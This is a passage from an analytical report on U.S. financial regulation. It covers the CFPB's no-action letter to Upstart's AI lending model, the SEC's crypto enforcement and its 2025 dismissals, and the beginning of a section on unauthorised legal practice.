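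The "traditional model" was a hypothetical one that Upstart built, not one belonging to a bank. It used ordinary application and credit-file information without machine learning, and Upstart compared how the two models treated its own applicants. The 16 percent is a proportion of the rate, not percentage points. In its 2020 application, Upstart put the 2018 gap at 3.57 points, which implies average rates of about 22 percent under the traditional model and 19 percent under its own. For 2019 the company reported larger gains, with 44 percent more approvals and rates 4.79 points lower.

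The numbers are promising, but Upstart produced them and the Bureau did not replicate them. The benchmark was also simple, which made it easy to beat. Upstart reported many more approvals than the models of three large banks at the same loss rate, but it had reconstructed those models itself.

Two other limits matter more for the later dispute. The figures combine the effects of new data and machine learning, so they don't show whether knowing an applicant's college improved anything. The fair-lending test measured whether Upstart's model produced larger disparities than the traditional one, so a gap between Black and white applicants could pass if it was just as large in the traditional model.

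The Bureau wrote that it did not endorse the company or its methods. Upstart nonetheless wrote on its blog that the 27 percent figure was "according to the CFPB".

### "Educational redlining" and the second letter

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a report called *Educational Redlining*. It argued that judging borrowers by their college can have an effect similar to redlining, the past practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. The group obtained Upstart quotes for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. On a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University, and a graduate of New Mexico State University, where many students are Hispanic, about $1,700 more.

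A few quotes are enough to prove that the college could change the price, but not to establish whether Black borrowers as a group paid more than their risk of default justified. Still, the finding raised that question, which the Bureau's published results could not answer, and senators wrote to Upstart about it that month.

The Bureau renewed the letter on 30 November 2020 for another three years. This time the Bureau itself promised not to act, and the promise extended to unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. It also asked for much more in return. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020), a law-firm blog, Upstart had to:

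- tell the Bureau about significant changes to the model before making them;
- hand over technical documents and performance reports at regular intervals;
- test the model, and groups of variables within it, for adverse effects on particular groups;
- look for less discriminatory models that would still meet its business needs;
- give the Bureau access to the code it used for this work.

About two weeks later, Upstart's shares began trading on Nasdaq. Around the same time, the company agreed with civil-rights and borrower advocates to appoint an independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) recounts that the monitor found "statistically and practically significant" gaps in approvals for Black applicants. These gaps do not prove a violation, since whether a lender broke the law also depends on business need and alternatives. The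 monitor and Upstart could not agree on how to assess compliance, and the monitor ended the arrangement and published a final report in March 2024.

### Why Upstart gave the letter up

On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the Bureau that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The Bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart then applied to have its no-action letter expire almost at once. According to Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company’s request to end no action letter* (2022), the company's reason was that it had to keep its models accurate while the economy was changing quickly. The Bureau ended the letter on 8 June.

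The Bureau later said that firms had used "bait-and-switch" tactics under its old policy, negotiating terms and then changing the product. That seems unfair to Upstart, which notified the Bureau before making the change, as its letter required, and gave up the letter when it could not wait for the review.

In its order terminating Upstart's no-action letter, the Bureau said it "has not performed the analysis necessary to conclude" whether the model violated the Act, although it had received Upstart's reports for nearly five years (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter*, 2022). The letter existed because it was unclear how the law applied to such a model, and neither the Bureau nor the monitor ever settled the matter. Yadav and Brummer (2019) argue in *Fintech and the Innovation Trilemma* that regulators who want clear rules, sound markets and financial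 innovation can achieve at most two of the three. Here the Bureau gave up clear rules, and other lenders with similar models learned nothing about what they had to do.

### Three policies in nine years

The Bureau wrote three no-action policies, and each lasted less time than a company might need to build a product that relied on it.

| | 2016 policy | 2019 policy | January 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
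| Who made the promise | Bureau staff | The Bureau | The Bureau, in a letter its director signed |
| Unfair, deceptive or abusive practices | Excluded | Could be included | Any law the letter named |
| Length | Three years for Upstart | Three years for Upstart | Two years |
| Action over past conduct | Possible if the facts were wrong or the firm broke its commitments | Only if the firm broke the terms | Only if a breach harmed consumers or the Bureau had granted the letter unlawfully |
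| End | Replaced in 2019 | Lapsed on 30 September 2022 | Withdrawn on 12 May 2025 |

The CFPB issued the 2019 policy under Trump appointees, and it lapsed under Rohit Chopra, a Biden appointee. ICBA, a trade association of small banks, reported Chopra's reasons in *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* (2022). The Bureau had concluded that the policies did not produce innovation that helped consumers and were not transparent or open enough to outside comment.

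Ten days before Trump's second inauguration, Chopra issued a replacement policy. An applicant had to prove an unmet consumer need, and wider access to its own product did not count. The Bureau would publish each application for 60 days of comment, invite the applicant's competitors to apply too, and refuse to give a letter to one firm alone. Recipients could not advertise the letter, which would end automatically if the product changed materially without the Bureau's approval.

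These conditions sensibly addressed earlier problems, but it is hard to see who would have applied. A startup would have had to show its idea to its rivals and wait for them, in exchange for two years of protection from one enforcer. The policy had little time to attract applicants. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB reboots policy statements for no-action letters and compliance assistance sandbox approvals* (2025) noted that new leaders could rescind it immediately, and in May they withdrew it along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Bureau can still decline to act without a policy, but firms lost the published process for asking it to. In June 2026 Elie Greenbaum, counsel to the Bureau's director, said that the Bureau preferred clear rulemaking to "regulation by enforcement", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Policy Update* (2026).

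Other American agencies kept the method, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose staff have sent no-action letters to crypto companies.

### Sandboxes and the value of being chosen

The Bureau also ran a sandbox from 2019 to 2022. Its approvals had more legal force than a letter because they relied on statutes that protect firms acting in good faith on an agency's approval. In December 2020 the Bureau approved Payactiv, which advances workers part of the wages they have already earned. It approved no other company in that business. The Bureau later found evidence that Payactiv's marketing suggested the approval was an endorsement. In June 2022 it warned that it might end the approval, and Payactiv asked it to do so.

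Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first such sandbox in 2016. It admits firms in batches to test products on real customers. The best evidence on the effects of admission comes from *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024). Because the batches started at different times, the researchers could compare the change in firms' fundraising after entry with the fundraising of firms that had not yet entered. Entry was associated with a 15 percent increase in capital raised and a 50 percent increase in the probability of raising any. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and to file patents. The researchers attribute the effect to lower regulatory costs and to less investor uncertainty about firms that were hard to judge.

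Selection may explain some of the effect on fundraising, but probably not all of it. The regulator may have picked good firms that would have raised the money anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones addresses much of this concern, because both groups passed the same selection. The comparison does less to address timing, because a firm may apply just as it is getting ready to raise money. Capital raised also doesn't measure whether customers were better off.

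If investors respond to the regulator's choice, the firms it turns away have reason to complain. Fewer than a third of applicants got into each round of the British sandbox, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American free-market think tank. CEI preferred Australia's version, in which any firm that meets published criteria can start testing without applying. Grennan (2026), in *FinTech Regulation in the United States*, supports sandboxes provided their operators credibly commit not to tilt the rules towards one participant. Some sandboxes outside finance, such as Utah's for legal services, also have to decide whom to admit.

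### Too weak to seek, or too generous

Commenting on the draft of the 2019 policy, CEI objected that Upstart had handed over proprietary data for the Bureau's first letter, a promise that staff could withdraw at will and that left the Bureau free to act over past conduct. "This is no assurance at all," it wrote. The Bureau had issued only one letter by then, which seems to support CEI's view, though LexBlog's *CFPB issues no-action letter to alternative credit lending platform* (2017) reported that the Bureau had always expected to issue very few.

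Upstart's behaviour is evidence against CEI's argument. It came back for a second letter, accepted more testing to get it, and called the first one "very valuable". CEI was considering the letter's legal protection, but Upstart also gained something to show banks and investors. The Bureau said in 2025 that Upstart became the market leader after the letter even though other companies had similar models, and that observers took the letter as a finding of compliance. This does not show that the letter caused the growth. Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021, but borrowing was cheap for everyone that year. Still, a reputation for official approval would explain why a company might want a promise with so little legal force, and why it would drop the promise once it was well known and the reviews began to slow it down.

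CEI argued more fundamentally that letters should not substitute for changing the law. It said that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives no basis for disparate-impact claims and that the Bureau should abolish them by rule. Such a rule would end the uncertainty for every lender at once, but it would also remove protection from borrowers whom a neutral-looking model treats worse for no good reason, the harm that worried Upstart's critics.

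The law professor Hilary Allen argues in *Fintech and Techno-Solutionism* that regulators have been too generous. She uses "techno-solutionism" to mean the mistaken belief that complicated social problems are mostly engineering problems. For example, fintech companies promise to bring poorer people into the financial system, but she thinks the obstacles are largely structural. Regulators who accept the promise tend to "wait and see", which she considers unacceptable because financial harm can be so serious. Waiting also gives companies time to turn their exploitation of legal gaps into lasting permission, a strategy Pollman and Barry call regulatory entrepreneurship. Allen wants officials to be sceptical and to start from what has gone wrong in finance before.

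Part of this criticism applies to Upstart's letter. The Bureau measured the benefit against a benchmark the company had built, and more approvals at lower rates do not necessarily leave borrowers better off. But Allen's argument is weaker against this product than against many others. Conventional scores predict poorly for people with short credit histories, and a model that predicts better could help some of them without any structural reform. The letter also produced evidence the Bureau would not otherwise have had. The Bureau's failure was to collect that evidence for years without reaching a conclusion.

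### What the Bureau left to the states in 2025

On 16 April 2025 the Bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta (2025), told staff in *2025 Supervision and Enforcement Priorities* to halve examinations of companies, avoid novel legal theories and focus on fraud with identifiable victims, with mortgages as the top priority. The memo gave lower priority to peer-to-peer lending, digital payments, student loans, remittances and consumer data. It also sought to raise the banks' share of supervision from under 40 percent to about 70 percent, its level in 2012. This was less drastic than halting oversight of all nonbanks, which is how American Banker's *CFPB shifts enforcement to states, stops nonbank oversight* described the memo.

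Paoletta also ruled out bias cases that rested only on statistics, limiting the Bureau to intentional racial discrimination against identified victims. Every lender with an AI model thus got much of what Upstart had negotiated, without filing an application, reporting any data or looking for a fairer model. The new priorities are easier to reverse than a rule, however, and the Act gives enforcers five years to sue. In November 2025 the Bureau also proposed ending disparate-impact liability under Regulation B. Orrick's *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion on special purpose credit programs* (2026) reports a final rule amending the regulation in April 2026, with effect from 21 July.

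The Bureau also applied the priorities to old cases. The CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025) reports that it closed 76 percent of its supervisory actions, nearly 1,500 of them, and dropped nearly twenty enforcement actions filed under its previous leaders. It also ended or modified more than twenty final orders, giving relief to companies that had already settled. In Protect Borrowers' *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB*, consumer groups counted more than 40 public enforcement actions dismissed or rolled back by July 2026.

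Enforcement has not stopped altogether. Greenbaum called the Bureau's agenda "robust" in June 2026. The Bureau has also promised to pursue banks that refuse or close accounts for discriminatory reasons, a practice known as "debanking". This could conflict with the pledge to avoid novel legal theories, according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*.

Paoletta told staff to move resources away from work that states can do, to avoid joint examinations with states unless a statute required them, and to hold back where a state was already investigating. Many fintech lenders are not banks, so this left much of their oversight to state licensing agencies and attorneys general. Venable (2025) expected some states to become more active as a result. States differ widely in how many staff they have and how willing they are to bring such cases, so borrowers' protection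 came to depend more on where they lived.

Massachusetts pursued the kind of case that the Bureau had abandoned. In July 2025 its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over claims that the company's AI model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. One factor in the model was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college.

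## Crypto and the move from case-by-case enforcement to dropped cases

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau promised not to act against Upstart and never determined whether the company was breaking the law. With crypto, by contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) spent most of a decade explaining the law mainly by suing companies, and it adopted no general rules for issuing or trading tokens. In 2025, the SEC's new leaders dropped the largest of those suits before an appeals court had ruled on the main legal question in them.

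A token is an entry in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and people can transfer it to one another without a bank. Some tokens, such as bitcoin, are not issued by a company. Companies sell many others to raise money, and the tokens then trade on exchanges such as Coinbase.

### When a token is a security

A company that sells securities to the American public must register the sale with the SEC and publish its accounts and risks, or qualify for an exemption. Exchanges and brokers that deal in securities must register too. The statutory definition of a security includes stocks, bonds and "investment contracts", a term Congress did not define.

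The Supreme Court defined "investment contract" in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company sold strips of a Florida orange grove. Most buyers also signed a contract under which a sister company tended the trees, sold the fruit and shared out the proceeds. The buyers received land, but the Court held that they were investing. Under the Howey test, a deal is an investment contract if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

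The DAO was a sort of investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain. In the spring of 2016, people bought DAO tokens with about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Token holders were to vote on which projects the fund would back and to share the earnings. The SEC applied the Howey test to the tokens in a 2017 report. Ether counted as money, the fund pooled it, and the promoters had advertised a return. The best argument against calling the tokens securities was that holders could vote, since people who run a business themselves are not relying on others. But they could vote only on proposals approved by curators, and Slock.it, the German company behind the project, had picked the curators. The SEC concluded that DAO tokens were securities.

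The law is harder to apply to a token after its first sale. Someone who bought an orange from the Howey groves was not buying a security. Chapman's *No Longer the Securities and Everything Commission* (2026) describes a similar principle that courts have followed in crypto cases. They do not treat a crypto asset as a security in itself, but look at the transaction and the promises the issuer made. A token can trade for years between strangers who have never dealt with the issuer, though many of them may still be betting on the issuer's work. Most of the big lawsuits were about those trades.

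### A report, a speech and a few narrow letters

The SEC did not punish anyone over The DAO. A hacker had already taken about a third of the money, and Ethereum's users had rewritten the ledger to get it back. The Commission published its findings as a warning to others and then began suing people who sold tokens without registering.

In June 2018 William Hinman, who ran the SEC division that reviews companies' disclosures, said in a speech that a token sold as an investment could later stop being one if its network became "sufficiently decentralized" that buyers no longer relied on any particular group. He thought ether had reached that point. Hinman was speaking for himself, and the Commission never adopted the speech as policy. Companies relied on it anyway, because it was the clearest thing any senior official had said. Emails released in the Ripple lawsuit five years later showed that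 some colleagues had warned him the speech's list of factors would confuse people.

The staff also tried no-action letters, as the CFPB had with Upstart. In April 2019 they told TurnKey Jet, a private-jet company, that they would not recommend enforcement action over its tokens. Each token cost one dollar and bought a dollar's worth of flights. Customers could not transfer the tokens outside the company's system, and the company could not use the proceeds to build that system. Pocketful of Quarters, which sold tokens for use in video games, received a letter on similar terms that July.

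Hester Peirce, a Republican commissioner, thought the TurnKey letter did harm because the token was so plainly not a security that a letter about it might make people think the law reached further than it did. That seems right, since a gift card does not need the SEC's permission. The letters also did not help companies whose tokens could be resold at a profit, which was the case people were unsure about.

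### Ripple and Coinbase

The SEC sued Ripple Labs in December 2020, the day before SEC chairman Jay Clayton left office. The agency alleged that Ripple had raised more than $1.3 billion by selling a token called XRP without registering. Exchanges stopped trading XRP and its price fell by more than half within days, so the first people to lose money from the suit were holders the SEC was trying to protect.

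In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple's direct sales of about $729 million of XRP to institutions were unregistered securities sales, but that its slightly larger sales on exchanges were not. She reasoned that buyers on exchanges were not investing in Ripple's efforts because they could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to another holder. Less than three weeks later Jed Rakoff, a judge in the same courthouse, rejected that distinction in a case against Terraform Labs, the company behind a failed cryptocurrency.

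Coinbase, the largest American exchange, had meanwhile petitioned the SEC in July 2022 for rules on how securities law applied to tokens and how an exchange could comply. Before answering, the SEC sued Coinbase on 6 June 2023 for operating as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. It refused the petition that December in a few paragraphs. Coinbase was then defending itself against the SEC's suit while challenging the refusal in court.

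In March 2024 Judge Katherine Failla let most of the SEC's suit against Coinbase go ahead, finding it plausible that some of the tokens on the exchange were traded as investment contracts. She dismissed a claim about Coinbase's wallet software. On 7 January 2025 she allowed an early appeal.

Six days later the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled on Coinbase's petition. It held that the SEC's refusal was unlawful because the agency had not adequately explained it, and sent it back for a proper explanation. The court would not order the agency to write rules, so the SEC remained free to choose between rules and lawsuits. Judge Stephanos Bibas added that the old rules fit the technology badly and that suing people under them raised constitutional concerns about fair notice.

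### The number of cases

In its yearly *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement* reports, the consulting firm Cornerstone Research counted 20 SEC crypto enforcement actions in 2021, 30 in 2022, 46 in 2023, 33 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. The SEC brought five of the 13 during Gary Gensler's last weeks as chair under President Biden.

The fall in cases therefore started a year before the change of government, though it became much steeper afterwards. The number of cases is also a poor guide to their size. Terraform's settlement of about $4.5 billion came in 2024, when there were fewer cases than in 2023.

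### The reversal at the SEC

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, the SEC set up a Crypto Task Force to write a regulatory framework. On 27 February it dropped its suit against Coinbase. The agency said the dismissal would help it reform its approach to the industry and did not rest "on any assessment of the merits" (SEC 2025). Mark Uyeda, the acting chairman, complained that the SEC had until then expressed its views on crypto largely through enforcement, without engaging the public. Coinbase's chief legal officer, however, called the suit itself "unlawful" and its end the "righting [of] a major wrong" (Weiss and Schwartz 2025).

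By the end of May 2025 the SEC had also dropped its suits against the exchanges Kraken and Binance, the software company Consensys and the trading firm Cumberland DRW. It closed investigations as well. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2025* (2025) describes a letter in which the SEC told the trading app Robinhood that it did not intend to act against the company's crypto business. SEC staff had formally warned Robinhood in May 2024 that they might recommend charges.

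The SEC said in the Coinbase announcement that the decision did not reflect its position on any other case. That was hard to believe at the time and harder to believe by May. Under Zachary Price's test for lawful discretion, officials need a reason specific to the case. The SEC's reason was that it wanted a new policy for the industry, and that reason applied equally to everyone it was suing for failing to register. In substance, this was class-wide non-enforcement carried out one case at a time. Nobody could do much about it in court, because an investor who wanted Coinbase sued would have had to overcome both *Heckler* and *United States v. Texas*.

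The SEC had less room to drop a case once a court had entered final judgment. It dropped its case against Coinbase before that point, and Coinbase paid nothing. In May 2025 the SEC and Ripple agreed to cut Ripple's $125 million penalty to $50 million and lift the injunction against it. Judge Torres had already entered final judgment and refused to change it, because parties cannot set aside a court's order by agreement. Both sides gave up their appeals in August, leaving the full penalty in force.

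The dismissals also ended the appeal in the Coinbase case, which would have given a higher court a good chance to decide whether ordinary trades on an exchange can be investment contracts. Torres and Rakoff still disagree on that question, and a future SEC can cite whichever ruling it prefers.

### The Justice Department's memo

On 7 April 2025 the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, sent prosecutors a memo called "Ending Regulation by Prosecution". The department, he wrote, "is not a digital assets regulator". He told prosecutors to:

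- stop pursuing exchanges, offline wallets and "mixers", which hide where coins came from, over what their users did or over unwitting breaches of regulations;
- charge licensing and registration offences only where the defendant knew of the requirement and broke it willfully;
- avoid cases that would require the department to argue over whether a token is a security, if another charge such as wire fraud would do;
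- close investigations that did not fit the new policy.

Blanche also disbanded the department's crypto enforcement team. He continued to prioritize cases involving fraud against investors or the use of crypto by terrorists, cartels and hackers.

These priorities guarantee little, as the case of Roman Storm soon showed. Storm had helped write Tornado Cash, a mixer that North Korean hackers used, and his lawyers argued that the memo described his case exactly. Prosecutors dropped part of one charge and took the rest to trial. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on two other counts. The department and Storm's lawyers disagreed about how the memo's sentences on users' conduct and unwitting violations applied to him, and only the department's reading determined whether the case went ahead.

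### Statements, letters and an interpretation

In 2025, SEC staff issued a series of statements about what they did not consider securities. The first, on meme coins (tokens based on a joke or a celebrity), came out the same day as the Coinbase dismissal. Later statements covered bitcoin mining, certain dollar-backed tokens and staking, in which holders lock up tokens to help run a network and earn more tokens.

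The SEC staff also resumed issuing no-action letters. In September 2025 they wrote to DoubleZero, which pays the suppliers of a fibre-optic network in tokens, and in November to Fuse, an energy company that rewards customers with tokens for actions such as shifting their electricity use. The new letters covered cases that might otherwise have led to a lawsuit. TurnKey's tokens had a fixed price and stayed inside its own system, but DoubleZero's began trading on exchanges within days of the letter.

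In March 2026 the Commission itself issued an interpretive release that sorts crypto assets into five categories. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Clarifies Status of Crypto Assets Under Federal Securities Laws*, it replaces the staff's 2019 framework but leaves in place the Supreme Court's Howey test, which the SEC cannot overrule. Under that test, a seller's promises can create an investment contract around a token that is not itself a security. Proskauer's *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets* (2026) notes that an interpretive release does not require notice and comment, the procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule and answers public objections. This let the SEC act quickly. It also means that the release creates no new legal obligations, according to Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026), although the SEC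 will apply the law in line with it.

Uyeda had objected to making policy without public input. The crypto industry got its first year of relief through dismissals, staff statements and private letters, none of which went through public comment either. The task force held open meetings, but they imposed no legal constraints.

Formal rules came later, when the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets on 18 August 2026. Dudek, Fallon and colleagues (2026) describe its two main exemptions in *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings*. A startup could raise up to $5 million over four years without publishing financial statements. A larger issuer could raise up to $20 million or $75 million a year, with more disclosure required at the higher level. The proposal would also override state registration requirements.

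The proposal's safe harbour would give Hinman's idea a procedure. An issuer would certify that it had finished or stopped the essential work it promised buyers, and the SEC would then treat the token as free of the investment contract. The test would be whether the issuer is still doing that work, which is easier to measure than Hinman's test of whether a network is decentralized. Issuers would have to publish the certificate with supporting analysis. The public had until 20 October to comment on the proposal.

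In September 2026 the SEC went further for ordinary company shares. CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026) reports on an "innovation exemption" that lets approved venues trade tokens representing listed shares without registering fully as exchanges. The SEC issued it without public comment, and it took effect at once and runs until 17 September 2031. Because the exemption is a formal waiver, the trading is lawful while it lasts. Netflix and Home Depot opted out of one new venue over worries about their share price. On 3 December the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said he wanted staff to start work on permanent rules in the coming months.

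### What Congress has enacted

Congress has passed one major crypto statute, the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which regulates payment stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth a dollar. Issuers need a licence and must hold a dollar of safe assets for each token, and the Act excludes licensed stablecoins from the definition of a security. It applies from January 2027 at the latest, and the Treasury was still writing rules under it in August 2026. Congress also cancelled a tax rule in 2025 that would have made some crypto trading websites report their users' sales, and the IRS cannot issue a similar rule without a new statute.

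The CLARITY Act, the bill that would settle the Howey problem, has stalled. It would define which tokens are securities, overseen by the SEC, and which are commodities, overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The House passed it in July 2025. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 it got 49 of the 60 Senate votes it needed, with every Democrat and four Republicans against. The bill expires on 3 January 2027. Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) considers passage before then unlikely and notes that House Democrats, who will then be in the majority, are discussing a broader bill that builds on a proposal for crypto investors' rights.

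### Was regulation by enforcement unfair?

The law mostly favors the SEC. In 1947, in another case involving the agency, the Supreme Court held that agencies may generally choose whether to make policy by rule or case by case. In *Regulation by Enforcement*, Brummer, Yadav and Zaring accept this but argue that the courts have never squarely decided whether an agency may use lawsuits as a substitute for detailed rulemaking, or to avoid its safeguards. They expect courts already wary of agency power to be least patient with an agency that appears to be trying to extend its jurisdiction.

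An agency might sue instead of writing a rule because Congress may not have given it clear power to write one. A lawsuit is also faster and can stop misconduct before it spreads. The drawbacks are that nobody outside the case gets to comment, the agency learns less, and enforcement is uneven, with some prominent firms in court and others left alone. A bad loss can also shrink the agency's authority. The SEC's record on crypto shows nearly all of this. It cleared Coinbase's stock-market listing in 2021 and later sued the company over the same business, but it had brought no case against FTX, an offshore exchange, before FTX collapsed in 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing.

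The crypto industry complains that enforcement came without fair warning, and its best evidence comes from government officials and judges. A senior SEC official had said ether was not a security, and SEC chair Gary Gensler later refused to tell Congress whether it was. Two federal judges disagreed within the same month about whether securities law covered token sales on exchanges, so a company's lawyers could hardly be sure.

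The evidence that enforcement came as a surprise is much weaker for companies that sold tokens directly to raise money. The DAO report had covered such sales in 2017, and Judge Torres rejected Ripple's fair-notice defence for its institutional sales. Coinbase also knew there was a risk. In 2019 it helped to found a group that scored tokens on how likely they were to be securities, and its listing documents warned investors that regulators might disagree with its judgements. It took the risk anyway, much as Uber did, though unlike Uber it could say that it had asked for rules.

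Atkins argues in *SEC Chair Atkins on Regulation Crypto Assets* that case-by-case enforcement drove investment abroad, where Americans had less protection, but he gives no figures. Crypto companies did move or threaten to, though the United States had the largest listed exchange in the world throughout. Gensler responded to calls for new rules by saying that rules already existed and that much of the industry's business depended on ignoring them. He was partly right, because an exchange that holds customers' money, matches their trades and sometimes trades against them is doing several jobs that securities law deliberately keeps apart. A rule tailored to crypto might have required the same separation, and the exchanges might have disliked it as much as the lawsuits.

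### Investor losses and conflicts of interest

Critics of the reversal first point to losses from crime and fraud. In *Digital Asset Regulation*, Werbach (2023) collected evidence from before the 2022 crash. Identified criminal addresses received $14 billion in crypto in 2021. Nearly 7,000 Americans reported crypto scams to the Federal Trade Commission in about eight months, with a median loss of $1,900. One 2019 study found that about 95 percent of the reported trading on lightly regulated foreign exchanges was fake. Werbach added that the $14 billion was only 0.15 percent of all transactions and that crypto is not mainly a tool for crime.

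These figures are a good reason to police crypto but a weaker reason to pursue the particular suits that the SEC dropped. Most of those suits were about registration, and a scammer who invents a fake exchange will not register under any rule. The FBI's count of reported losses from crypto fraud rose from $5.6 billion in 2023 to $9.3 billion in 2024, a year in which the SEC brought 33 crypto cases. Losses might have risen faster without enforcement, so the increase doesn't prove that enforcement failed. Any specific estimate of how much investors will lose because the SEC dropped the Coinbase case is a guess.

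The better argument is that official enthusiasm sends buyers a signal. Stark (2026), a former head of the SEC's internet enforcement office, told a Senate hearing that the only basis for valuing most tokens is the hope that another buyer will come along. In such a market, he argued, enthusiasm from the country's chief investor-protection official works as an advertisement. He offers no measurement of this effect, but it resembles the Upstart case, where people took a narrow staff letter for approval.

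Conflicts of interest are easier to document. Trump's meme coin went on sale three days before the inauguration, and the staff statement that meme coins are generally not securities came out six weeks later. The analytics firm Chainalysis found that about 764,000 wallets had lost money on the coin by May 2025, while the people behind it had collected about $320 million in trading fees. In February 2025 the SEC asked a judge to pause its fraud case against the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun, who had put $75 million into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. ProPublica reported that Blanche held more than $150,000 in crypto when he signed the Justice Department memo. The department said its officials had cleared the matter in advance.

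The *New York Times* reviewed the crypto cases that the SEC inherited in 2025 and found that the agency had dropped, paused or softened more than 60 percent of them. Defendants with ties to the Trumps were among those who benefited. The newspaper found no sign that the President had pressed the agency over any one case. None of this shows that money bought a particular decision, and a commission that thought the old policy was wrong would have dropped the Coinbase case anyway. But outsiders cannot tell whether money or a policy disagreement explains a dismissal. A discretionary dismissal comes with a press release rather than the record of reasons and comments that a court can read when an agency makes a rule.

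Werbach compares crypto with the early internet, where he argues all three branches of government had to act before anyone could tell legitimate online businesses from illegitimate ones. With crypto, the dismissals took the main question away from the courts and the Senate has not voted to settle it, so the agencies are left to decide almost everything outside stablecoins.

### What a later administration could undo

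Atkins said in August 2026 that only legislation could protect the SEC's work from "a future rogue regulator". Over the previous eighteen months, the agency's new leaders had quickly reversed their predecessors' policies. Some of their own changes would be easier to reverse than others.

| Change | Form | What a later administration could do |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, Kraken and Binance suits dropped | Dismissal "with prejudice" | Not refile the same claims, but sue over later conduct |
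| Robinhood investigation closed | Staff letter | Reopen it until the limitation period ends |
| Justice Department memo | Internal policy | Replace it in a day |
| Statements on meme coins and staking; DoubleZero and Fuse letters | Staff views | Withdraw them |
| March 2026 interpretation | Commission release | Replace it by a vote, with reasons |
| Tokenized-share exemption | Commission exemption to 2031 | Revoke it early by a vote |
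| Regulation Crypto Assets | Proposed rule | Abandon it; once final, repeal it through a new rulemaking |
| GENIUS Act | Statute | Nothing without Congress, except rewrite the rules under it |

Opponents could also tie up new rules in court until the administration changes. Trump's regulators used pending lawsuits to abandon several Biden-era rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Agencies to Set Crypto Policy as Bill Stalls, Limiting Industry’s Gains* (2026), which quotes a crypto executive who feared a "Gensler 2.0 type scenario".

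States could also still bring their own claims. Seven weeks after the SEC dropped its suit, Oregon's attorney general sued Coinbase under state securities law, making much the same allegations, and said that states had to fill the gap. The override in Regulation Crypto Assets would limit such suits over tokens sold under its exemptions.

Under the five-year limitation period, the SEC can sue for penalties over a token sale made in June 2025 until June 2030, more than a year after the next President takes office. A final rule would protect companies well, because the securities statutes protect anyone who followed a Commission rule in good faith, even if the Commission later rescinds it. This protection may not cover an interpretive release, and it does not cover staff statements. But a company sued in 2029 could show a judge that the Commission had published its view that such tokens were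 not securities, which is stronger support than the speech by Hinman, a staff official, that Coinbase could cite in 2023.

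## Online legal services and enforcement led by the legal profession

Critics of the SEC's retreat on crypto pointed to conflicts of interest, since officials held tokens and the president's family sold them. In legal services the conflict is permanent, because lawyers often decide when to act against businesses that compete with lawyers.

American states forbid people to practise law without a licence. State courts have claimed the power to police "unauthorised practice" for more than a century, and most states also make it a misdemeanour. The stated aim is to protect the public from incompetent or dishonest advisers.

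### A ban that covers almost any legal help

The practice of law is poorly defined. Engstrom and Knowlton (2026), in *Unauthorized Practice*, cite Arizona's definition, which covered whatever lawyers "customarily have carried on from day to day", and Mississippi's, which covered "any exercise of intelligent choice" in advising someone about their legal rights. Read literally, such definitions make it an offence for a neighbour to help with a court form, and they also apply to court clerks and software companies. Rhode and Ricca (2014), in *Protecting the Profession or the Public?*, add that accountants, estate agents and insurance agents could hardly give intelligent advice without touching on the law.

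A rule this broad leaves most of the decisions to whoever enforces it. Depending on the state, that may be the attorney general, a local prosecutor, a committee of the state supreme court, or the state bar (the professional body for lawyers). In the American Bar Association's *2012 Unlicensed Practice of Law Survey*, 23 jurisdictions reported active enforcement and nine said that theirs was inactive or non-existent. Arkansas had no definition of unauthorised practice, and an official there told Rhode and Ricca that this was not a problem because it gave her committee "leeway".

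The ban helps keep legal help expensive. Engstrom and Knowlton report that even fairly inexperienced lawyers cost about $300 an hour, and that both sides have a lawyer in only about a quarter of civil cases.

### What the enforcers reported

In the summer of 2013, Rhode and Ricca, then both at Stanford, surveyed the heads of enforcement bodies by email and then by telephone. They got answers from 47 bodies in 42 states and the District of Columbia. They also read 103 court decisions from the previous ten years.

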